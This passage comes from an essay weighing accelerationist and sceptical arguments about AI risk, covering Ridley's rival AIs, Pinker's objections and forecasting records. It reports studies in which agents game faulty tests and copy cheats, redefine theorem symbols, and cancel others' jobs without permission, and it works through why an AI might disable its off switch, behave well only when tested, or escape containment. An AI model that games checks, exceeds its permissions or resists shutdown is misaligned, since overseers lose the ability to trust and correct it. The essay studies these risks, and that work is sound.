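But other things usually aren't equal. England's equation has three more terms, which can easily outweigh the dissipation. A state is also more likely if it is closer to thermal equilibrium, if the system could more easily return from it to where it started, and if the paths leading to it dissipate similar amounts of energy. The LessWrong essay, which accepts England's derivation, gives the example of a tree. Sunlight eventually becomes heat whether it hits leaves or bare soil, so the total dissipation is about the same with or without the tree. The same is true of the whole planet. Mercury receives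 roughly as much sunlight in total as Earth does, and turns it into heat without life.

The theory does not cover the universe as a whole, because as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe supplies it with energy. Even if the universe did favour whatever produces the most entropy, intelligence would be a poor way to produce it. According to the essay's calculations, dropping a mass of nutrients into a black hole left by a dead star would produce more entropy than bacteria could by feeding on it for any number of generations.

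England may have explained something about how life can arise, but his equation gives no reason to expect that competition among AI companies will turn out well, or that anyone will correct a particular mistake. The e/acc case is stronger without the physics. Central planners do know too little, and a system with one point of control can fail all at once. This is also a good argument against letting a single AI gain control of everything, though that conclusion does not appear in the notes.

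In e/acc, the warning sign is an organisation's loss of resources to its competitors, and an organisation that fails shrinks or disappears. The notes don't mention anyone else it harmed. Their only claim about timing is that an adaptive system would outperform a controlled one on "sufficiently long timescales", which could be longer than a human life. Their criterion for survival is that intelligence continues, in any kind of body, so a failure that replaced people with machines need not count as a failure. Simon promised much more, because he said that later generations of people would benefit.

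### Ridley's rival AIs

Ridley responds more directly than Andreessen or e/acc to the possibility that one AI could take over. According to the Rational Optimist Society's *Ridley*, he told a London conference in 2026, "It's not it. It's them." He thinks people wrongly imagine a single AI when there will be "a whole ecosystem of different species of AI". He said viruses and great white sharks would kill us if they could, but none of them takes over the world because other living things constrain them. He expects rival AIs to constrain one another in the same way. He put this as "Use an AI to catch an AI" in an interview summarised in McBride's *New Podcast*.

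Several companies make powerful AIs, so Ridley's picture is more accurate than that of a single superintelligence with no rivals. The argument also fits his earlier work, since he has long maintained that the best kinds of order emerge without anyone in charge. OpenAI already uses AI to catch its strongest models when they look for gaps in its barriers, though people assign the task and act on the results.

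The analogy has a serious weakness, because rivalry among predators limits each predator but doesn't necessarily protect the prey. Foxes, stoats and buzzards compete for rabbits, but they all still eat them. Similarly, Ridley's ecosystem might prevent any one AI from dominating the others while all of them took land, energy and money from people. To keep people safe, at least some of the AIs would need a reason to defend them, and competition alone doesn't provide one.

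Humans are an exception to Ridley's rule. Other species competed with humans for food and territory, and some preyed on them, but even together these species did not stop humans from taking over most of the planet's good land. Rivals can restrain one another only while they are roughly equal. If one AI improved much faster than the rest, the others would be no more able to restrain it than other animals were to restrain humans.

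Ridley's warning signal is one AI detecting another's misbehavior. The misbehaving AI may then lose money or computing power, but anyone it has already harmed also suffers from the failure. Correction might be very fast, because the AIs doing the checking would work at the same speed as the one being checked, which human inspectors could not do. It is less certain that people would survive the failure, because an ecosystem can be stable for a species while a great many of its members die. No virus has wiped out humanity, but the Black Death killed roughly a third of Europe's population or more before it subsided, and competition from other germs did not stop it.

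### Do AI agents keep one another honest?

Researchers have begun to test how AI agents behave in groups, and the early results mostly count against the idea that many agents are safer than one. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report the fault.

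Agents rarely cheated when they worked alone. In the first experiment, 7 percent did. Vaid then let agents see what their teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

The "accepted" label worked rather like a false price. Simon and Andreessen both assume that people are rewarded for solving the problem. Here, the automatic check rewarded agents for work that didn't solve it, and other agents copied whatever had earned the reward. Bad ideas can spread through the same kind of exchange that Ridley has always emphasised as a way for good ideas to spread quickly.

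Using an AI to catch cheating by other AIs helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat on the record still cheated. Early warnings from honest teammates worked much better than late ones. After a warning in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat on the record had no label, compared with 82 percent if the check had already accepted it.

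The results are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat himself in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with one bad test, and most of the agents ran on the same OpenAI model. The effect of seeing an accepted cheat also didn't always last. When a fresh agent took over with only an earlier agent's notes, it cheated on a new problem 39 percent of the time if the earlier agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32 percent if the earlier agent had seen none.

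One result supports Ridley. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. If different companies' AIs have different weaknesses, a mixture of them may be safer than many copies of one. But Vaid notes that another team found nearly the opposite, with an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI one. A model that is honest in one setting therefore can't safely be assumed to be honest in another.

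In a Google DeepMind study, some agents did object when others cheated. The company set 100 agents to work on mathematical problems and told them not to cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent changed what the symbols in a theorem meant, which made an unproved conjecture trivially true without altering its text. The system added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick, and the group "solved" the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. According to the technology site tbreak, about 24 percent of the agents acted as whistleblowers. They outnumbered the cheats, and they checked the fake proofs, warned the others and filed complaints, but they had no means of stopping the cheating.

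In real incidents, agents may not even complain. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a swarm of agents that used a message board to share ways to cheat, and finds no evidence so far that any of them tried to report or stop the others. It suggests that this is because only agents already looking for ways to cheat were likely to find the board.

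Agents can also fail without cheating, because each assumes the problem belongs to somebody else. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It was impossible to do both, so the models had to choose between safety and money. A team of one manager and eight programmers chose much less safely than a single agent running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's.

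Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and less likely to fix the problems they found. These differences statistically accounted for about 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less of the gap on a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview did nearly as well in a team as alone on the second task, so more capable models are not consistently worse in teams. The study covered only Claude models, and every team consisted of copies of one model working towards a shared goal.

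Letting the agents talk in a group chat or review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable fix was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down what safety required. This suggests that somebody has to be responsible for catching errors, which counts against trusting order to emerge by itself. Hayek might not have objected, since he opposed central planning of whole economies, not managers within companies.

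Paliskara and colleagues tested agents whose interests differed. In one of their four settings, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent, and the agents shared one overnight budget for using an AI model. The budget was too small for everyone's work. Teams using Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, measured by the value of the jobs they finished, while a single agent acting for everyone achieved 64 percent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent as teams grew from 4 agents to 16. Agents running on OpenAI's models and on the Chinese model Qwen often cancelled or shrank one another's jobs without permission, and episodes with such interference usually scored higher than others in the same scenario.

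Simon would have noticed that nobody charged for the shared budget. Without a price, an agent with a trivial job had no reason to leave room for an important one. The researchers didn't test a price, so their results are evidence against relying on many agents without one, but they are weak evidence about Andreessen's markets. When the researchers added a leader with instructions to put the most valuable jobs first, the teams of four and eight did better than the single agent. In another setting, a clinic with a full calendar, better instructions without a leader raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. All four settings were simulations that the researchers had designed to create conflict over something scarce. An AI judge decided whether agents had consented to losing their jobs, and the researchers had not checked it against human judgement.

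None of these experiments tested whether rival AIs would stop one of them from taking over. The agents in Vaid's study had nothing to lose if a teammate cheated, and those in Srinivasan's were all on the same side. The agents in Paliskara's study had conflicting interests and cancelled one another's jobs, but they were competing for computing time, and none could have seized control of anything larger. A fair test of Ridley's idea would need AIs from different companies, with the power to stop one another and a strong reason to use it. It would also have to let them make a deal with the strongest AI instead, as weaker countries have often done when a neighbour began to win.

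## Doubts that AI could or would take over

Rival AIs matter as a safeguard only if an AI could take over and might try. Many AI-risk sceptics doubt that it could, or that it would try. Simon never had to argue this, but his successors do, and Steven Pinker made the arguments that other sceptics repeat most. Some of them would apply to AI however capable it became. With these he identifies real mistakes in the more lurid scenarios, but he doesn't show that the danger is small. His other arguments depend on AI being weak, and most of those are now badly out of date.

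Pinker set out his case in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay for the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*. In the magazine *Skeptic*, Michael Shermer listed seven reasons to doubt that AI is an existential threat and credited two of them to Pinker.

### Would an AI want power?

Pinker separates intelligence from motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. He argues that human brains combine reasoning with an urge to beat rivals and accumulate resources because natural selection is competitive, but that people need not build that urge into a machine.

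Pessimists accept nearly all of this. It is close to the orthogonality thesis, one of the statements that Yudkowsky challenged Bryan Caplan to deny. They reply that an AI with almost any goal would find money, computing power and access to other systems useful, and would usually fail to achieve that goal if somebody switched it off first. It would therefore have a reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown even if nobody had made it want either. Nick Bostrom defended this idea, called instrumental convergence, along with the orthogonality thesis in a 2012 paper. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had earlier imagined a machine that is asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis and takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers.

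In November 2026 an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a very hard problem, without seizing anything. That is mildly reassuring, but the theory predicts a grab for power only when the AI expects it to help. Suppose an AI has a 90 percent chance of finishing its task if it keeps running, and a 10 percent chance that somebody turns it off first. If it leaves the off switch alone, it succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. If it disables the switch, and people catch it and shut it down with probability *p*, it succeeds with probability 0.9 × (1 − *p*). Disabling the switch is the better plan only if *p* is below 10 percent.

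An AI that people would probably catch misbehaving therefore has a reason to behave well, whatever it wants, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what a more capable AI would do. The same problem affects an argument that Skeptic takes from the science writer Michael Chorost. He thinks any AI with desires will have to develop a moral sense because humans will punish it for behaving badly, but that might work only as long as humans are able to punish it.

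OpenAI's accidents in 2026 are some evidence for instrumental convergence. The model that escaped in September presumably sought help from an outside chatbot because that was useful for its task, and it didn't need an alpha male's temperament to do so.

Still, instrumental convergence proves less than some pessimists suggest. It gives an AI one reason to seek power, but other reasons can outweigh it, just as most people don't steal a stranger's wallet even though they would find it useful. Developers might train an AI to care about staying within its permissions, or to accept being switched off. In Quillette's *There’s Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History*, an interview from December 2023, Pinker said that keeping itself in power, or even alive, need not be among an AI's goals. That's true, but an AI could still have a reason to stay in power, because power would help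 it achieve its other goals. The real disagreement is about whether developers can reliably train an AI to have aims that would restrain it, and Pinker's distinction between intelligence and motivation doesn't settle that.

The distinction between intelligence and goals also rules out the more comforting suggestion, made in Skeptic, that a superintelligent AI might climb what the philosopher Peter Singer calls the "escalator of reason" and come to care about others. If an AI's goals don't come from its intelligence, then being intelligent wouldn't make it kind, just as it wouldn't make it want to dominate.

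### Understanding an instruction and following it

Some pessimists worry less that an AI would be ambitious than that it would take its instructions too literally. In the best-known story, somebody tells an AI to make paperclips and it turns the world into paperclips, people included. Pinker calls such scenarios self-refuting because they require an AI brilliant enough to rearrange matter and rewire brains, yet too stupid to see what its owner meant. In his view, intelligence includes working out what a speaker intends and balancing conflicting goals.

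Pinker was largely right about comprehension. Today's models usually understand what people mean, so they are poorly described as genies that misread wishes. But a system can understand an instruction, and know that its owner objects to what it is doing, without being motivated to comply. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reaches this conclusion from Pinker's own premises. His *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now* points out that if skills are separate from motives, it should be easy for a very intelligent system to pursue goals that look insane to us.

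Vaid's experiments on cheating show a minor version of this. Nearly all the agents that had seen a teammate's cheating accepted then cheated too, although their instructions forbade it. It is hard to explain this as a misunderstanding.

### One scale or many skills

Pinker also rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that animals have a little of, humans more, and future machines vastly more. He calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", each with its own knowledge of how to do something, such as recognise a face or simulate the climate. He therefore thinks it makes no sense to ask when AI will exceed human-level intelligence. In the Quillette interview he added that general intelligence, as psychologists measure it, is only a correlation, in that people who do well with words tend to do well with numbers and shapes too. He thinks this describes differences among people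 and can't be extrapolated to a machine 100 times smarter than Einstein.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, and that if models keep improving, one will eventually surpass humans. He cites studies that found a general factor of ability in rats and primates. He argues that AI models seem to have one too, because those that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics.

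The evidence from AI models is weaker than it seems, because each generation gets more computing power and more of its developers' attention than the last. Cars made in 2020 have better brakes, engines and radios than cars made in 1960, but nobody would infer that a general factor of car quality makes radios good. But Alexander says that models often gain skills that nobody specifically trained them in, which is harder to explain this way.

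Alexander's argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. An AI that took over would need particular abilities, such as breaking into computers, making long plans and deceiving people, and it could have all of these as separate skills. In Robbins (2026), *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody in the novelist's voice, "Rand" asks "Smarter at what?", which is a good question for both men. Pinker's view easily explains how an AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle with AI research, but it gives no reason to expect the missing skills to include the dangerous ones.

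An AI could also have limits and still be dangerous. Aaronson observes that Isaac Newton's brain was limited by the width of the birth canal and by how much food his ancestors could find. Newton was probably nowhere near the best that physics allows. A machine free of those limits could outthink everyone while falling far short of omniscience.

### How fast an AI could learn

Pinker's best argument is that an AI can't work out everything by pure calculation. He writes that it would have to form explanations and test them against the world, one domain at a time, at a speed set partly by how quickly events happen. Reading the whole internet wouldn't be enough, because it contains only what people already know. He adds that without human help an AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat", since somebody has to build its processors and connect it to anything it might control.

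This is a strong objection to stories in which an AI improves itself over a weekend and then rules the Earth. It also holds however capable AI becomes, since a drug trial takes time no matter who designed the drug. But it implies only that a takeover would be slow, and a slow takeover could still be dangerous. Aaronson imagines a mammoth looking over the first humans and concluding that intelligence is only one advantage among many and that mammoths are much bigger. The mammoth was right in the short term. Humans took between ten thousand and a million years to become a catastrophe for other animals, but those animals did not use the time to prepare.

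Some kinds of learning are also quick. A program that attacks another computer can find out within seconds whether the attack worked. And people are unlikely to keep a useful AI cut off from the world. Companies already give agents access to networks, and they build data centres because doing so is profitable. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, the AI gets control of factories after it has cured most diseases and convinced people that it is safe. Pinker's objection works if an AI must force people to help it, but not if they are glad to help.

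### Testing before handing over control

If a dangerous AI would need human help, people could withhold it until they had tested the system, and Pinker thinks they would. He points out that deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, and complains that pessimists write as if engineers would one day hand the world to an untested machine. He says the way to avoid a malevolent, all-powerful computer that nobody can tamper with is not to build one.

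He says governments and engineers made technology safer by using accident statistics. That record is therefore much weaker evidence about a danger whose first accident might be too severe to recover from.

Unlike a bridge, an AI may be able to tell that it is being tested. If it expects to be caught misbehaving during a test, it has the same reason to behave as the AI with the off switch, so passing may show only that it recognised the test. The test itself can also be dangerous, as it was for Hugging Face.

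Pinker says that the pessimists' stories require people who are both gifted enough to design an omnipotent AI and "so idiotic" that they would give it control without testing how it works. But clever people can also overlook something, as OpenAI's staff did before the September escape.

Aaronson doubts that people would hold back from building a dangerous AI. They built nuclear weapons, for reasons that seemed morally impeccable at the time, and a dangerous AI would be harder to contain because anyone can copy code. Ridley hopes that good AIs could stop the bad ones, but Aaronson thinks that anyone planning this already agrees with most of what the pessimists say. Still, he is not a pessimist about AI in particular. He wrote that other threats were much more imminent, and joked that we should be so lucky as to survive until AI becomes our worst problem.

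### Pinker's exchange with Alexander

Pinker returned to the subject in autumn 2026, after Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, arguing that formal debates reward zingers and are poor at finding the truth. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", though the article's subtitle says the dangers of AI are real. According to Robbins, both men want governments to regulate AI without banning it, so they are closer on policy than their tone suggests.

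Pinker (2026) replied at greater length in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with the worse of the two endings of *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote. In that ending, an AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in mid-2030, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points", a phrase Robbins quotes. Four days later, Pinker was a guest on Shermer's podcast, in an episode titled *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*. The episode's summary includes the question of where these precise-sounding odds come from.

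Pinker had given part of his answer in the Quillette interview, where he accused pessimists of refusing to multiply the improbabilities. If a story has ten steps and each is 80 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of about 11 percent. At 50 percent a step, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. This is a good reason not to believe in the chemical spray. But Alexander's estimate covers every way AI might kill everyone, and we can infer little about the total from the improbability of one detailed route. Similarly, a chess player can be nearly certain of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict a single move of the game.

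Pinker is right that nobody can calculate the odds. Alexander's range is a judgement, and people who share his assumptions could reasonably choose a very different number. But nobody can calculate that the risk is negligible either. If the numbers are moods, that is a reason to treat them all as tentative, including a sceptic's 0.1 percent.

### The claims that went out of date

In the 2019 essay, Pinker mixed these general arguments with claims about the AI of the time. He presented them as separate reasons for doubt, so one kind can be wrong even if the other is right.

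| Pinker's claim in 2019 | Does it depend on the state of AI? | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence does not include a wish to dominate | No | Sound, but an AI could seek power as a means |
| Knowledge needs testing against the world | No | Sound, and a reason to expect a slower takeover |
| Engineers test before they trust | Partly | They do, but models have escaped during tests and training |
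| AI is "nowhere near achieving general intelligence" | Yes | Very hard to defend |
| AI succeeds only where no abstract or stepwise reasoning is necessary | Yes | False |
| No program has "made a move toward taking over the lab" | Yes | Models have compromised parts of a lab's systems, though none has taken one over |

The dated claims were fairly accurate when Pinker made them, but he was wrong to expect them to last. Alexander recalls a debate in 2022 about GPT-3, which could not reliably count the trophies on a table after somebody put down two and then added one. Alexander expected such failures to disappear in larger models, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. In February 2023 Pinker noted that ChatGPT couldn't infer that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that it would improve exponentially. Later models answer such questions easily.

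Pinker, who has spent much of his career arguing that children need innate help to learn language, has conceded some of this. He told Quillette that language models had learned subtle points of grammar from examples alone, which he would have guessed was unlikely. He did not conclude that his other guesses about AI's limits might be equally unreliable.

Alexander says that progress will level off eventually, but that nobody has a good argument for where. It might stop just short of human ability, but that level isn't special for machines.

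### Forecasts that were too cautious

Pinker was not alone in underestimating AI progress. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Anyone who had expected what they promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

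| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
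| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd made the first two forecasts himself, and he was more optimistic than most. The problem in the last row concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

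*AI 2027*, the boldest scenario, is the obvious target for anyone who thinks that pessimists exaggerate, and it did predict faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted, and later raised the figure to about 75 percent. At that rate, what they expected in 18 months takes 24. This error is much smaller than that of the median researcher, whose forecast for mathematics was wrong by 28 years.

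Most of the failed forecasts here came from people who expected too little of AI, although failed forecasts are supposed to support the sceptics. Simon, who ridiculed forecasters for assuming that technology would stand still, might have recognised the mistake. People who judged AI by how GPT-3 handled questions about trophies made a similar one.

Todd's results need the same caution as the lists of failed doomsayers. Most of the misses are closer to one large error than to five separate ones, because progress sped up in 2024 and forecasters didn't know whether the faster trend would last. Much of the record also comes from tests with checkable answers, where AI does best. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters were cautious about the economy, expecting no large effects on output or employment by now, and there haven't been any.

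Most importantly, these forecasts were about AI's abilities. Todd's scores don't measure whether people can control a fast-improving AI, and such an AI may turn out to be quite safe. But the scores do remove a popular reason for not worrying about AI yet.

### Capability sceptics in 2026

A paper from the end of 2025 shows how quickly that reason can fail. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) examined the argument behind *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which is that AI will improve itself in an intelligence explosion, producing a superintelligence whose goals prove lethal. He tested each step against the record of 2023 to 2025 and concluded that current models were "narrow, statistically trained artefacts" without the properties that would make such a catastrophe plausible. He also thought a speculative bubble had heightened the fear, with trillions of dollars of investment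 in fast-depreciating hardware hiding disappointing revenues.

Within a year, "narrow" no longer fitted systems that could prove famous conjectures and also run long software projects. By July, revenues no longer looked disappointing. AI could still be in a bubble, because investors can overpay for something that sells well, and a crash would slow AI down. But a crash would be no more evidence that advanced AI is safe than the dotcom crash was evidence that the internet was unimportant. El Louadi's better point is that three years of records showed no intelligence explosion. There still hasn't been one, at least in the sense of an AI improving itself without people.

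He also correctly described the models as opaque, but their opacity supports the other side, because it is harder to check what a system is trying to do if nobody can see how it reaches its decisions.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and former student of Pinker's, is probably the best-known sceptic of AI's capabilities, and his record is mixed. Todd reports that when Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make great advances in mathematics, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". But Marcus has never assumed that weak AI is safe, and he signed the 2023 pause letter. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the idea that humanity may be gone by 2030, but says that AI is already doing harm and poses many real risks. He thinks constant talk of the end of the world has made those harms worse. He was wrong about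 mathematics, but that doesn't make him wrong about 2030, since killing everyone is a different problem from proving a theorem, and people would try to prevent it.

### Institutions and the pace of change

A more durable kind of scepticism accepts that AI is improving quickly but doubts that society will change as fast. In 2019, Pinker accused the pessimists of "technological determinism", by which he meant ignoring the laws and habits through which societies control their inventions. He used censorship as an example. Europe burned heretics when people wrote with quills, while the most technologically advanced countries today are among the freest, so he thinks a country's freedom depends far more on its institutions than on its technology. This is decent evidence about how governments use tools, but it is less clear how it applies to a tool that can act on its own.

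The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, and object to treating it as a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They also warned that readers won over by the disappointing launch of GPT-5 might have misunderstood their thesis, which was never that AI would stop improving.

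Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the latest and best current case for moderation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep rising fast and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they think people and organisations, which change more slowly than software, will set the pace of AI's effects. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years. They criticise people who say superintelligence will remove such delays, and also people who point to the delays without asking how to make trials faster.

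This position has held up much better in 2026 than El Louadi's. It predicts rapid progress on tests and slow change in the economy, which is what Todd found. Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between tasks that a computer can check and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

The weakness of this argument is that institutions slow down only what needs their cooperation. A new drug has to get past a regulator, a hospital and a doctor, but OpenAI's models didn't need anyone at Hugging Face to approve the break-in. Institutional delays may therefore hold back AI's useful effects more than its harmful ones. Kapoor and colleagues seem aware of this, since they want a broad set of defences against AI's risks and say that resilience, the most neglected of them, must become central. Their argument is about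 where to put defences, so citing it as a reason to do nothing is a misreading.

### A universal problem solver with limited powers

Accelerationists and many sceptics agree that the pessimists are wrong about AI, but they describe AI in opposite ways. Andreessen's manifesto calls it "a universal problem solver". Pinker thinks no such thing can exist, and rejects the idea that intelligence is "a miraculous elixir with the power to solve any problem". He was criticising people who fear AI, but his criticism applies at least as well to Andreessen.

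Accelerationists and capability sceptics can both draw on Simon. Accelerationists can cite his belief that ingenuity turns shortages into plenty, which implies that far more ingenuity ought to produce far more plenty. Sceptics can point out that his inventors were people who knew their jobs, tried things and often failed, and that he didn't think they could solve everything.

Sceptics and accelerationists can't pool their arguments. Suppose a sceptic sees a 10 percent chance that AI will ever be powerful enough to take over, and a 10 percent chance that an AI with that much power would do so. The sceptic's overall risk is 1 percent. An accelerationist who is certain that AI will become that powerful must raise the first number to 100 percent, which makes the overall risk 10 percent. Someone who cites the 1 percent risk but also counts on such a powerful AI to cure disease is using two different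 forecasts. On the sceptic's forecast, any benefit that needs so powerful an AI has at most a 10 percent chance of arriving.

Andreessen avoids this inconsistency. He grants AI enormous power but denies that it has goals of its own, so his confidence depends entirely on there being almost no chance that AI would try to take over. Neither Pinker's argument about gadgets nor the length of clinical trials supports that view. Andreessen also has to explain why models that supposedly have no goals of their own have broken out of their containers to finish a task.

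A sceptic could try to combine the views by supposing that AI will be brilliant at medicine and energy but poor at the skills a takeover would require. That could happen if intelligence is a collection of separate abilities. But breaking into computers is already one of the things AI does best, and it can practise that at the speed of software, whereas cancer drugs have to go through slower trials in patients.

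## The cost of holding technology back

A real chance that AI will take over does not settle whether to slow it down, because people would die waiting for cures that AI might have found. Simon's successors have good historical reasons to distrust calls for restraint, since fear of overpopulation helped two governments justify forcing sterilisation or abortion on millions of people. But we can roughly estimate the harm from a short delay to AI, and a small reduction in the risk of extinction would outweigh it. The argument for speed is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a pause.

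### Population control in India and China

In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, which let her arrest opponents and censor the press. Her son Sanjay then led a drive to sterilise the poor. The Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* says officials with quotas to fill rounded men up and threatened to take away their food rations, housing permits and jobs unless they agreed to a vasectomy. Hundreds of men died, possibly thousands. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*, teachers could expel pupils whose parents had not been sterilised. The Breakthrough Institute estimates that over 6 million people were sterilised in 1976, while Smithsonian estimates more than 8 million in 1975 alone. India's population still grew by about a quarter between 1971 and 1981.

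Pessimists Archive presents this campaign and China's one-child policy as the result of governments adopting Ehrlich's ideas. Ehrlich did sympathise with the method. In *60 Minutes Guest Supported Forced Sterilization for Indians*, the newsletter writer jjmilt quotes a line from *The Population Bomb*: "Coercion? Perhaps, but coercion in a good cause." Ehrlich told Smithsonian magazine that the book's main contribution was to make population control an acceptable topic of debate, and the magazine reports that he did not feel responsible for the abuses. He had wanted the United States to press other governments into vasectomy campaigns. He had not called for brutality, but that is a weak defence given that he had defended coercion in print.

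Ehrlich approved of India's campaign, but it would probably have happened without him. In 1965, three years before his book, the Indian planner Ashoka Mehta called for a war on population growth in which "some will get hurt", according to the journal Confluence. The Indian History Collective notes that both the programme and the use of coercion began before the Emergency. The historian Rebecca Jane Williams argues in *Storming the Citadels of Poverty* that officials saw family planning as a technical fix for poverty. Foreign institutions also encouraged them. The Ford Foundation's representative in India designed and financed large family-planning programmes, and The New York Sun reports that the World Bank pressed India to sterilise many more people. Ehrlich's book made this kind of work more popular in the West, and he deserves some blame for that.

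Western forecasters influenced China's one-child policy more directly, but the forecast was *The Limits to Growth*, not Ehrlich's. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh (2003) traced the policy's core ideas to Western science, above all to the work of the Club of Rome. Her *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) showed how a missile scientist, Song Jian, adapted that work and persuaded China's leaders that limiting nearly every couple to one child was the only solution.

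But China was already using coercion. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015) dates it to the years after 1970, when local officials monitored women's menstrual cycles and harassed those with unauthorised pregnancies until they agreed to abortions. Births per woman fell from nearly six to under three during the 1970s, before the one-child policy began. By 1978 the leadership was considering a one-child limit, and Song's projections then made the idea look scientifically justified. So the forecasters seem to have helped make an existing coercive programme harsher. In 1983, China carried out 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations. Ridley complains that, as far as he can tell, the Club of Rome has never acknowledged its part.

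Restraint was also unnecessary in China and India. China's East Asian neighbours brought their birth rates down just as far through economic growth and voluntary programmes. India fed itself by growing new varieties of wheat and rice. The Breakthrough Institute gives much of the credit for this to government research, guaranteed prices and subsidised fertiliser, which counts against crediting free markets alone.

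This history is good evidence that governments can use forecasts of catastrophe to excuse cruelty. It is weaker evidence against the pause the Future of Life Institute asked for, because telling a few companies to stop training models for six months is nothing like sterilising people by force. Yudkowsky's plan for enforcing a ban is a closer parallel. In a passage Zimet quotes, Yudkowsky wants nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent large training runs. If he is wrong about AI, his remedy could kill far more people than India's did.

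### Deaths from delay

Pessimists Archive also argues that holding AI back will kill people who could have been saved by new drugs discovered with AI's help, and it calls the pause letter "ethically ruinous". Andreessen likewise calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He says AI could also prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire.

Accelerationists are right that the deaths faster technology would have prevented count. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can name the patient who would have lived if a drug had arrived a year earlier. But calling them murder confuses the issue, because someone who supports a pause is trying to prevent deaths and may be mistaken about how to do it. And if failing to hasten a cure were murder, an investor who funded a social network instead of a cancer drug would be guilty too.

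The charge also assumes that a pause in training would delay medicine by the same amount. The delay might be shorter, because researchers could keep using existing models and drugs that already exist would go through trials at the same speed. But if the pause drove researchers out of the field, the delay could be longer than the pause itself.

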